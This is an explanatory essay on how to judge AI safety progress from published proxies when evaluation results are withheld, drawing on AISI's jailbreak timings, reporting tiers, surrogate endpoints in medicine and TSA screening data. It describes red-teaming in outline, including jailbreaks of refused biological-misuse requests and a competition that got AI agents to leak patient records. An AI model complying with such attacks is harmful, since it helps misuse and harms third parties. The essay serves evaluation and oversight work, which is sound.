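# Proxy metrics for AI safety progress when evaluation results cannot be disclosed

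## Why safety results are withheld and what is published instead

A proxy metric for AI safety progress is a figure or statement used in place of test results the public cannot see. AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators hold such results. Some would help an attacker, some are state or commercial secrets, some describe unfixed flaws, and some are covered by a contract that forbids publication.

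A typical case is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The report compared how long testers took to make two models, released six months apart, answer requests about biological misuse that they had been trained to refuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to do this with the older model. The newer one took more than 7 hours and a new kind of attack. AISI did not name either model, and it withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" without mentioning that the comparison concerned biological misuse. The figure matches the reported times (7 hours is 42 times 10 minutes), but nobody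 outside the institute can repeat either test. The testers also bypassed the safeguards on both models, as they have with every system AISI has tested.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *Safeguards* are protections such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its output. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. A *red team* is a group of people hired to find ways a system fails. The *hidden quantity* is what the reader wants to know and the reporter cannot publish. The *proxy* is whatever the reporter publishes as evidence about it, in this case the figure of 40.

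### Three things "safety progress" can mean

People use "safety progress" to mean changes in a model's capability, the strength of its safeguards, or the remaining risk. These can move in different directions.

Capability is what a model can do when nothing holds it back. To measure it, AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version of the model, because a refusal can hide an ability (*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025). A rising capability score is usually bad news for safety. In the *Trends Report*, for example, people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for viral recovery, compared with people who had only the internet. Developers have said they will add protections when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous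 ability, called *capability thresholds*.

Safeguard strength is how much skill and effort an attacker needs to get harmful help from a model. AISI found almost no link between safeguard strength and capability, even though a more capable model might be better at spotting a trick. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). AISI judged that resistance depended instead on how much work a company had put into its defences. Developers' own safety frameworks also typically assess capabilities and mitigations in separate stages, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

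Remaining risk depends on both, and on factors outside the model, such as who is trying to misuse it, whether a novice could act on its answers, and what other models are available. AISI cautioned that compliance in its 40-fold comparison may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. Anyone can also download open-weight models and strip their safeguards, and according to AISI's report, these models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. A company could therefore make its best model 40 times harder to jailbreak while the overall danger grew. AISI has written that it cannot turn evaluation results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling, meaning an account of how an ability could lead to harm. The 40-fold figure is therefore decent evidence about two models' safeguards against one kind of request,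 but weak evidence about risk.

### The reasons for withholding

The reason for withholding a result affects what a reporter can publish and when. Some reasons lapse after a while. Some cover only the method of a test, so the reporter can still publish the score.

An *information hazard* is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Examples include questions about handling a dangerous virus and a working jailbreak. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. The hazard therefore lies mainly in the method. An average score is of little use to an attacker unless it is published with the model's name, which would help him choose a model. This reason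 for withholding information does not expire on its own, because a harmful method remains usable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign for each restriction and set a date or condition for reviewing it. A public log would record the date, the signatories and the categories of material withheld, so that anyone could contest a restriction that had passed its date.

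Classification is secrecy that a government imposes to protect national security. It can cover both methods and results, since a result may reveal what the government knows about hostile groups. State evaluators are useful partly because they can use such knowledge in their tests, and AISI notes that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. AISI was still working out how to share findings that might bear on national security, even with the developer. The government decides when classification ends, and outsiders can rarely plan around the date.

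Unfixed flaws are the easiest case. The result itself is dangerous to publish, but the reason for withholding it is temporary. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators may share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. For open-weight models, only the preset time applies because, as AISI points out, a developer cannot repair a jailbreak in a model that runs on other people's machines.

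Trade secrets cover training data, private test sets and the details of how a company builds and checks its models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that sharing training data would help evaluators work out what dangerous things a model may have learned, but would put intellectual property at risk. It also explains that sharing internal evaluation results would let outsiders verify a company's safety claims, but would create more work and more chances of a leak. Trade secrecy mostly protects a company's methods. Some of it ends when the company releases the model, and the rest lasts as long as a competitor could profit from the information.

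Developers can also cite trade secrecy when they have other motives for withholding results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which discusses giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, notes that developers may fear the discovery of improprieties that damage their reputation or expose them in court. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, similarly notes that without legal protection from liability, companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. These motives concern the results themselves, especially bad ones. Readers cannot tell from a *redaction*, the removal of a passage or figure from the public version of a document, whether the missing material is dangerous information about a pathogen or something that would embarrass the developer. Charnock and colleagues would therefore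 give the developer only a narrow right to redact, and have the evaluator state whether the missing material matters to the conclusions.

Contracts between evaluator and developer can forbid publishing anything, including results, while they are in force. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that those pilots should not be called audits. Terms vary more now, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published reports on unreleased models independently of their developers. METR still sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes relationships with AI companies in the information it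 sorts, so in principle even the existence of a test could be confidential.

Where no contract applies, publication may be up to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework in which the developer aims to share relevant information with government if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk. The developer decides what to share and does not commit to publishing an evaluation report.

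The last reason is to keep test questions out of training data. A model that has met the questions during training can answer from memory, so its score means little. AISI therefore wants non-logging guarantees, which are promises from the developer not to record what the evaluator types in. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) argues for openness about aims and methods. According to AISI's summary in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the post makes an exception for hazardous datasets and jailbreak details, partly to avoid such contamination. This reason justifies withholding only the questions, and only until the evaluator retires the test. AISI, for example, keeps two sets of more than 280 chemistry and biology questions private, but it has published human experts' scores on them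 (48% and 38%) and how models compared.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

Several of these reasons usually apply to the same evaluation report, so the useful question is which parts can be shared with whom. For biological evaluations, the Forum's March 2025 brief sorts information into three tiers according to who can receive it. The Forum calls the brief preliminary, and its publication list, which runs to July 2026, shows no later edition. STREAM, a separate reporting standard, covers what a public report should contain.

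| Tier | Items that normally stay in the tier | Items that may move, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level evaluation methods; methods and results of public benchmarks; profile of human participants; study limitations | Models tested; example tasks; analysis methodology; key high-level findings |
| 2. Trusted networks (government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators) | In-depth evaluation methods | Fully specified threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation of results; high-level account of techniques used to enhance the model |
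| 3. Private (those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer or a government agency) | Training data; private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

For the public tier, the Forum wants reports on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to include one sample question with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, blanked out. It also wants them to include the model's accuracy, the human baseline where people took part, and the general risk level before and after safeguards. A similar arrangement to the tier for trusted networks is already in operation. In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement, described in *FMF Information-Sharing*, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

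Experts disagreed most openly about enhancement techniques, the extra tools or training that bring out a model's full ability. Many wanted these made public, since a score means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. Too few experts agreed to this, and the brief suggests that a report might instead give the hours spent.

Some experts told the Forum that developers should show more of their evidence when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level. Each choice is sensible on its own, but over a series of reports the public would see detailed evidence for reassuring results and little more than a risk level for alarming ones, and a sudden drop in detail would itself hint at trouble.

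The Forum's members are the companies whose models are being tested. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure for outside reviews of companies' internal practices: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter.

### What the public receives

The public gets several kinds of substitute. Some are bare counts, like the US government's count of the evaluations it has done. A count needs a *denominator*, the number of tests, models or hours it came from, and publishers often leave this out. Others are *attestations*, in which an outside party publicly confirms that it saw the withheld evidence and states what it concluded. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted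 otherwise. Cryptographic proofs are the newest idea. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores them, along with special hardware, as a way to evaluate a proprietary system while protecting both sides' secrets.

| Substitute | What the reader sees | Hidden quantity it should indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Number of tests run, flaws found or flaws fixed | Safeguard strength or remaining risk, by way of how much testing and repair took place |
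| Substitute tests | Score on a safer task that calls for similar skills to the dangerous one | Capability |
| Expert hours | Time a red team needed to find a jailbreak, such as AISI's 10 minutes and 7 hours | Safeguard strength |
| Verdicts | A risk level such as "high", or a statement that a model has or has not crossed a threshold | Capability if the verdict ignores safeguards, remaining risk if it counts them |
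| Reviewers' statements | An attestation such as METR's | Whichever quantity the withheld evidence concerns, often remaining risk |
| Cryptographic proofs | A mathematical check that a stated test on a stated model gave the claimed result | Capability or safeguard strength, as far as the test measures it |

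## When a proxy can validly stand in for a hidden quantity

A proxy is evidence about a hidden quantity only if a known relation links the two and that relation stays the same from one report to the next. For a count of flaws, the relation is simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of a count

Suppose a developer announces how many flaws its testers found this year. The testers examined N models, and each model has f flaws on average. They find any given flaw with probability d. The developer then reports a share r of what they found, perhaps because it has not yet fixed the rest. Multiplying the four terms gives the count a reader should expect:

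expected count = units tested × flaws per unit × chance of detection × share reported

In symbols, C = N × f × d × r. The reader usually wants f and gets only C. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can drift:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested (N) | 10 | 20 |
| Flaws per model (f) | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of finding each flaw (d) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share reported (r) | 1 | 1 |
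| Expected count (C) | 60 | 120 |

The count doubles while the flaws per model halve. Chance would not explain a gap this large, because there are 200 flaws to find in each year, and if testers find each one independently, the count will typically differ from its expected value by only 6 or 7.

Publishing the number of models helps less than one might hope. The testers found 6 flaws per model in year one and 6 per model in year two, so a reader who knew the denominator would conclude that nothing had changed. To recover the halving, the reader has to know about detection too. Dividing year two by year one gives:

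change in flaws per unit = change in count ÷ (change in units × change in detection × change in share reported)

With the numbers above, that is 2 ÷ (2 × 2 × 1) = ½. A change in the count is evidence about flaws only if the developer publishes every term in the brackets or holds it fixed. Holding a term fixed is often easier, because a developer that doesn't know whether its testers find 30% or 60% of flaws can still give the same people the same test and the same number of hours each year. The unknown chance of detection then cancels out.

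The chance of finding a flaw depends on the flaw as well as the testers. Suppose a model has 10 easy flaws, which testers find half the time, and 10 hard ones, which they find a tenth of the time. They should find 6. If the developer then fixes all the easy ones, the same team working the same hours should find 1. The number of flaws found would fall by five-sixths even though only half the flaws were fixed. Developers mostly repair what testers find, so I expect this count will usually make repairs look more complete than they are.

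The equation also requires everyone to agree on what counts as one flaw. A jailbreak that works on all ten models could count as one flaw or ten. The fraction r may also be skewed, since the reporter can choose which flaws to include. Statistical methods for estimating how many flaws testers missed can sometimes provide d, but they rely on further assumptions.

### Level, direction, bound and ranking

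A figure that is useless for one claim may be perfectly good for another. A reader might use a count to support any of these:

| Claim | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Level | "Our models have about 20 flaws each" | The reader knows N, d and r, or has good estimates of them |
| Direction | "Flaws per model have fallen" | N, d and r are the same in both years, or the reader knows enough about how they changed |
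| Bound | "Our models have at least 60 flaws between them" | Every flaw counted is real, and nobody has counted it twice |
| Ranking | "Model A has fewer flaws than model B" | The test is equally good at finding flaws in both models, and the developers report equal shares |

The level of a hidden quantity is the hardest thing to estimate from a proxy, because any error in the detection rate, d, directly changes the estimate. If testing finds 60 flaws across 10 models, a detection rate of 0.3 implies an average of 20 flaws per model. If the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the average could be anywhere from 15 to 30.

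A claim about direction needs much less information. Suppose the developer will say only that its testing got no worse and that it reported at least as large a share of its findings. In the invented example, the count per model stayed at 6, so the flaws per model cannot have risen, apart from chance variation. If the count had gone up, the same assurance would not have shown whether the models got worse, because better testing also raises the count. It is therefore worth looking for cases where testing improved but found fewer flaws.

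Ranking models by the number of flaws found can fail when a test finds a larger share of one model's flaws than another's. If model A has 20 flaws and testers find 30% of them, they should expect to find 6. If model B has 12 flaws and testers find 60%, they should expect to find about 7, so B looks worse even though it has fewer flaws. This could happen if the testers had spent years working on B's predecessors and had never seen a model like A.

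Bounds matter most for claims about danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can show a model has at least a certain ability, but cannot show that it has no more than that. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a public cybersecurity benchmark. A project named Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The 5% was a valid lower bound on the model's ability, but treating it as an upper bound would have badly understated the danger.

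For safeguards the asymmetry is reversed, because a successful attack puts an upper bound on their strength. The UK AI Security Institute's expert took more than 7 hours to jailbreak the newer of its two models, which showed that an expert could do it in about that time, but not that nobody could do it faster. In both cases, a test can prove that something is dangerous more easily than it can prove that something is safe.

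I think the argument against upper bounds is slightly too strong as a general rule. If a model had 10 flaws and testers had a 30% chance of finding each, they would miss all 10 only about 3% of the time, so a clean result would be decent evidence that the model had fewer than 10 flaws. But this inference requires a minimum value for d, the chance of finding each flaw, and Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators then need only be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, and developers can help by giving evaluators versions of the model that attackers cannot get. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet even this standard.

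### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Most proxies have no equation like the one for counts. For example, nobody can write a formula that predicts the amount of misuse from a red team's hours. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with *surrogate endpoints*, which they measure in place of the outcome they care about when that outcome is slow, rare or expensive to observe. A trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

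It is tempting to accept any surrogate that correlates well with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter standard. He required that a test for any effect of the treatments on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. To make this something a statistician could check, he turned it into conditions on the rate at which patients suffer the outcome. Write λ(t) for that rate at time t (the death rate, say, among patients still alive), S for the patient's surrogate measurements up to then, and x for the treatment. The two main conditions are:

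λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

The vertical bar means "given". Under the first condition, once you know a patient's surrogate measurements, you learn nothing more about the risk of death from knowing which treatment the patient received. The surrogate must therefore capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. The second condition requires the risk to vary with the surrogate. Prentice also had to rule out the case in which a treatment changes the surrogate but the effects of those changes on the average risk exactly cancel out.

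Later papers often state the criteria as a checklist. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four: the treatment must affect the outcome, the treatment must affect the surrogate, the outcome must depend on the surrogate, and the surrogate must fully account for the treatment's effect on the outcome. The last criterion is Prentice's first condition and the most important of the four.

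Prentice's own example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this condition is. Researchers hoped to judge screening programmes by how many women developed advanced cancer, without waiting for deaths. For this to work, the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death. It must also be narrow enough that, among women who meet it, screened women are no less likely to die than unscreened women. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder. A developer that counts only "critical" jailbreaks has a similar problem in defining "critical".

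Prentice also insisted that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories could help to compare educational programmes aimed at preventing lung cancer, but would be useless for comparing preventive medicines.

For AI safeguards, the "treatment" is whatever the developer changed. Suppose the proxy is the number of hours a red team needs to find a jailbreak, and the developer trains its next model to resist that team's favourite methods. The team now needs many more hours, but an attacker who uses other methods succeeds as quickly as before. If the developer had reached the same number of hours by making the model harder to fool in general, the risk would have been lower. The hours alone therefore do not determine the risk, and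 Prentice's first condition fails. Red-team hours are a much better proxy when nobody designed the change in safeguards with the red team in mind.

### The surrogate paradox

A proxy can be wrong about even the direction of an effect. A treatment can make outcomes worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate leads to better outcomes. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed this in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and named it the *surrogate paradox*. It can occur even when a surrogate meets several of the formal definitions that statisticians had proposed.

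A treatment that improves a surrogate can still worsen the outcome, most easily through a side effect. Suppose a treatment improves the surrogate by a units, each unit improves the outcome by b, and the treatment also changes the outcome by c through some other route. The total effect is a × b + c. If a drug improves a reading by 10 points and each point saves one life per thousand patients, we would predict from the reading alone that the drug saves 10 lives per thousand. But if the drug also kills 30 patients per thousand through a side effect that doesn't change the reading, the net result is 20 more deaths per thousand.

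Averages can produce the paradox without any side effect. Suppose every jailbreak of an old model takes 5 hours, while on the new model half the attempts take 1 hour and half take 19. The average has doubled to 10 hours, and more hours are never worse for the defender. But if attackers give up after 4 hours, none of them get into the old model and half of them get into the new one. The example satisfies Prentice's first condition, since the hours fully determine who gets in. A statistician can use his criterion to test whether there is an effect, but not to establish its direction. Publishing the shortest times as well as the average would solve the problem in this case.

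A proxy and a hidden quantity can also be correlated because they share a cause. Careful developers may have both hard-to-jailbreak models and little misuse because they do many things well, including monitoring their customers. Another company that copied only the jailbreak resistance might not reduce misuse.

Statisticians have since looked for conditions that rule out the paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test on observed data, unlike earlier ones. Such tests help an insider who has the relevant data but do little for a member of the public who has only the proxy.

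The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a reasonable proxy can be badly misleading. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The trial tested whether certain drugs that suppress those beats saved lives.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors recruited patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and a drug had worked in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already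 shown the hoped-for improvement in the proxy, so it is hard to attribute the result to the drugs failing to improve it.

After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final analysis, as summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. Two-thirds of the deaths came from disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

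CAST is an example of the paradox only if the extra beats cause deaths. They may instead be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not have helped. Either way, the beats were a misleading proxy. They predicted risk well among people who were not taking the drugs, but this did not show what would happen when doctors used the drugs to suppress them. The same problem could arise with any safety metric that a developer starts trying to improve.

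### Guns at airport checkpoints

A published count and the hidden rate behind it rarely both become public, but something close to this happened with US airport security. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, publishes the number of guns its officers find at checkpoints. They found 6,678 in 2024, about 94% of them loaded (TSA, 2025), compared with 6,737 in 2023. In its review of 2024, the agency listed the guns among its achievements, alongside a record 904 million passengers screened (TSA, 2025).

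In the count equation, N is the number of passengers, f is the number of guns per passenger, and d is the chance that officers spot a gun. TSA publishes N, but d is missing. Aviation24.be reports 7.4 guns found per million passengers in 2024 and 7.8 in 2023, and the 2024 figure agrees with TSA's totals.

A version of d leaked in June 2015. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News story, cited officials briefed on the results, who said that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one test, a man set off an alarm, and officers patted him down but missed the fake bomb taped to his back. A CNN story carried by WTVR, *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015), said government officials had confirmed the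 results to CNN. Fortune (2015) took the figure from ABC, so it is not further confirmation. The failure rate was 95.7%, which these reports gave as 95%.

The government's public account was vaguer. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, testified to a congressional committee that November as the department's inspector general. He could say only that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport, because TSA had classified the results, and any trends or comparisons drawn from them, as Secret. ABC and CNN wrote of dozens of airports, while Roth testified that there were eight. They were almost certainly describing the same tests, since CNN attributed them to Roth's office and expected its report later that summer, and Roth dated his report to September. Even so, the public record does not confirm the leaked figure of 67 of 70.

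Screeners caught 3 of 70 test items, or 4.3%. Taken at face value, that rate suggests that passengers brought about 156,000 guns to checkpoints in 2024 (the 6,678 guns found, divided by 0.043). But 70 tests is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 0.9% to 12%, which would put the number of guns between 56,000 and 750,000.

I would not believe any of these numbers. The tests behind the leaked rate were nine years old by then, and the department had changed its procedures in response to them. The testers were also trying to sneak several kinds of item through, and a passenger who has forgotten a pistol at the bottom of a bag is presumably much easier to catch. If officers find 90% of such guns, passengers brought only about 7,400. The published count is as consistent with that figure as with 156,000, so it cannot establish how many guns passengers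 brought. Adding the leaked rate does not fix this, because it was measured with different kinds of items and carriers.

It is also unclear what a change in the rate means. A drop from 7.8 to 7.4 guns found per million passengers could mean that fewer people brought guns, or equally that the officers' detection rate fell from 50% to a little over 47%. TSA (2024) had already published both counts for the first nine months of that year (5,028 guns and more than 678 million passengers), so the ambiguity did not come from a missing denominator. The count does show that passengers brought at least 6,678 guns to checkpoints. For anyone worried about a determined attacker, the 70 covert tests were far more informative than the count of thousands of guns, despite the small sample.

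How much more informative the test results were depends on who the testers were, and officials disagreed about that. Fishel and colleagues recalled that in 2013 the head of TSA had described the agency's undercover testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Failing to stop such people might not show much about how well checkpoints would stop ordinary attackers. But Roth testified that his testers in 2015 were auditors with no special knowledge or training. Techdirt's *TSA* quotes the agency's reply that the tests had covered only "a discrete segment" of its capabilities, but Roth had said his office designed them to test the checkpoint as a whole. Because the methods and results were secret, outsiders had little evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

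Roth's office had published a more useful finding about checked baggage in September 2014, when it reported that screening had not improved since its previous review in 2009, despite an investment of more than $550 million. The office could report this without disclosing any detection rates. It had tested the same system twice and seen both sets of results, so it could support a claim about the direction of change. A reader who knew only about the spending would probably have guessed that screening had improved.

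### Calibrating a proxy against the hidden quantity

*Calibrating* a proxy means checking it against the hidden quantity in cases where someone can see both. For AI, that person might be an employee of the developer, a government evaluator or an outside reviewer with access to the withheld results. They would check whether, in past models, the hidden quantity improved when the proxy did.

Medical statisticians have developed ways to check whether a surrogate measure can stand in for a patient outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe how the field moved from Prentice's conditions to pooling data from many trials, which produced two measures of a surrogate's quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One describes how closely the surrogate tracks the outcome among individual patients. The other, the trial-level R², describes how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate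 predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. They quote guidance for the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that an association among patients is not enough, particularly if it comes from a single trial.

The causal diagrams in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* show that a treatment may affect survival entirely through the surrogate, partly through it, or by a separate route. In the last case, the treatment changes both the surrogate and survival, but changing one does not affect the other.

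For AI safeguards, the equivalent of a trial is a change the developer made to its models or their protections. For the proxy to be valid, the changes that added the most red-team hours should also have brought the largest falls in the hidden rate of harmful answers. Finding that, within one model, the requests that took longest to jailbreak also produced the least harmful answers is not enough. An insider could calculate the R² across changes and publish it with the number of changes, while keeping all the hidden rates secret.

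That number will usually be small. Suppose a developer has six past changes to learn from and finds a correlation of 0.9. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.99. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes six independent cases, and successive models from one company have a lot in common.

Another medical measure that would suit AI reports well is the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which one can conclude that the outcome has improved too. In an invented example, a developer might find that the hidden rate sometimes got worse when red-team hours rose less than threefold, but always improved after larger rises. If the developer published this threshold, readers would know to ignore a 50% rise and take a 40-fold one seriously.

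A calibration goes out of date when the models or the test methods change. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 100% through a change of method alone, so any established relation between the old score and real hacking ability would have stopped holding. Some statisticians are studying how much change a surrogate can tolerate. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites 2025 work on how resistant a surrogate is to the paradox when conditions differ between studies by a limited amount. But a new kind of model may differ from its predecessors by an amount nobody can limit in advance, and then the only safe course is to repeat the check.

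Weir and Taylor similarly recommend that regulators approve more drugs conditionally, based on a surrogate, and then reassess them in trials that measure the final outcome. AI developers could do the same in cases where their reason for secrecy expires. A company that published only a count while it was fixing a set of flaws could release the full results a year later, and readers could see how well the count had reflected them.

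An obvious objection is that calibration is rarely possible. It is hard even in medicine, where patients' deaths provide an outcome to check against. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls Prentice's definition scientifically sound but impractical for most trials. With AI, the outcomes that worry people most are catastrophes that have not happened. An insider can calibrate a published proxy against a withheld test score, but that score is itself only a stand-in for the real danger, and nobody can yet calibrate it against a catastrophe.

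I think this objection is largely correct, and that it limits what calibration can achieve without making it pointless. A reporter has the most room to mislead about how the published figure relates to the withheld one, but an insider can check that relationship.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and let outside experts review the justifications. One such assumption is that a model which fails the test task could not succeed at the dangerous one. This holds only if the harm requires the tested skill, and it fails if there is another way to cause the harm that the evaluators did not think of. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, especially for AI systems acting on their own. In those cases, they would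 limit conclusions about a model to the specific tests it took. They would also have regulators halt development when the justifications are inadequate, but this proposal is much more contentious and does not follow from the case for publishing the assumptions.

A stated assumption may still be wrong, but other people can challenge it. The 5% score for GPT-4 Turbo rested on the assumption that the testers had got the model's best performance. Because the benchmark was public, another team could try harder and show that they had not. Outsiders cannot rerun a secret test, but if the developer states how much help the model had and how many attempts it was allowed, an expert can still object that it should have had more of both.

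## Counts of tests run, flaws found and flaws fixed

Counts are the easiest results to release because a total contains no detail that an attacker or a competitor could use. The lack of detail also makes counts easy to misread. The most common mistake is to treat a count of work done as a count of results.

### Evaluations completed

In May 2026 the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The figure appears in one sentence of a press release from NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI. The release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is about new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

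The release does not define an evaluation. The agreements it describes cover tests before a model is released, assessments afterwards and other research, so 40 evaluations could mean 40 models tested once each or ten models tested four times each. The director of AISI, its British counterpart, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 models (Beaumont, 2025). Because that figure counts models rather than evaluations, comparing the two does not show which government has done more testing.

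In the count equation, a total like this is only N, the number of units tested. It is decent evidence that CAISI has staff who can do the work and that companies let them see unreleased models, but it doesn't show what they found.

CAISI has published some results, but they are not a fair sample of the 40. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites two reports, dated September 2025 and May 2026, on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the web page for CAISI under its new name, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI could test them without the developer's permission and had no American company's secrets to protect. The published results are not a reliable guide to how the unreleased American models performed.

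Publication then slowed. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security. They also told it to remove its May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, apparently the release that contained the count. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* had repeated the figure, so there is a press record of it even without the release. The senator's letter asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

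The halt was partial. CAISI must have assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry test it had developed with the centre, along with findings from roughly 30 models, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. But by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The latest total on the centre's own page is from May.

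A future total of models assessed under the executive order may be even less informative. The order sets up a classified process for assessing how well models can hack, but Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that it does not publicly define the "covered frontier models" it applies to. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the government announces that it has assessed 12 covered models, readers will not know whether 12 models qualified or 50. A fraction, such as nine of the 11 major models that American companies released that year, would be much more useful and would still disclose no results.

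### Three summaries of one competition

A count of flaws is closer to what most readers want, but one set of tests can yield several accurate figures that leave very different impressions. This happened with a public competition in spring 2025, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents (models that can act through software tools) break their own rules. AISI and several AI companies sponsored the competition, which ran on a platform owned by the security firm Gray Swan.

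*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the set-up, which had 22 models and 44 simulated jobs. Each job had a specific bad outcome for participants to aim at, such as getting a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records or a sales agent to charge ten times the legal maximum for insulin. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American institutes could rule on appeals.

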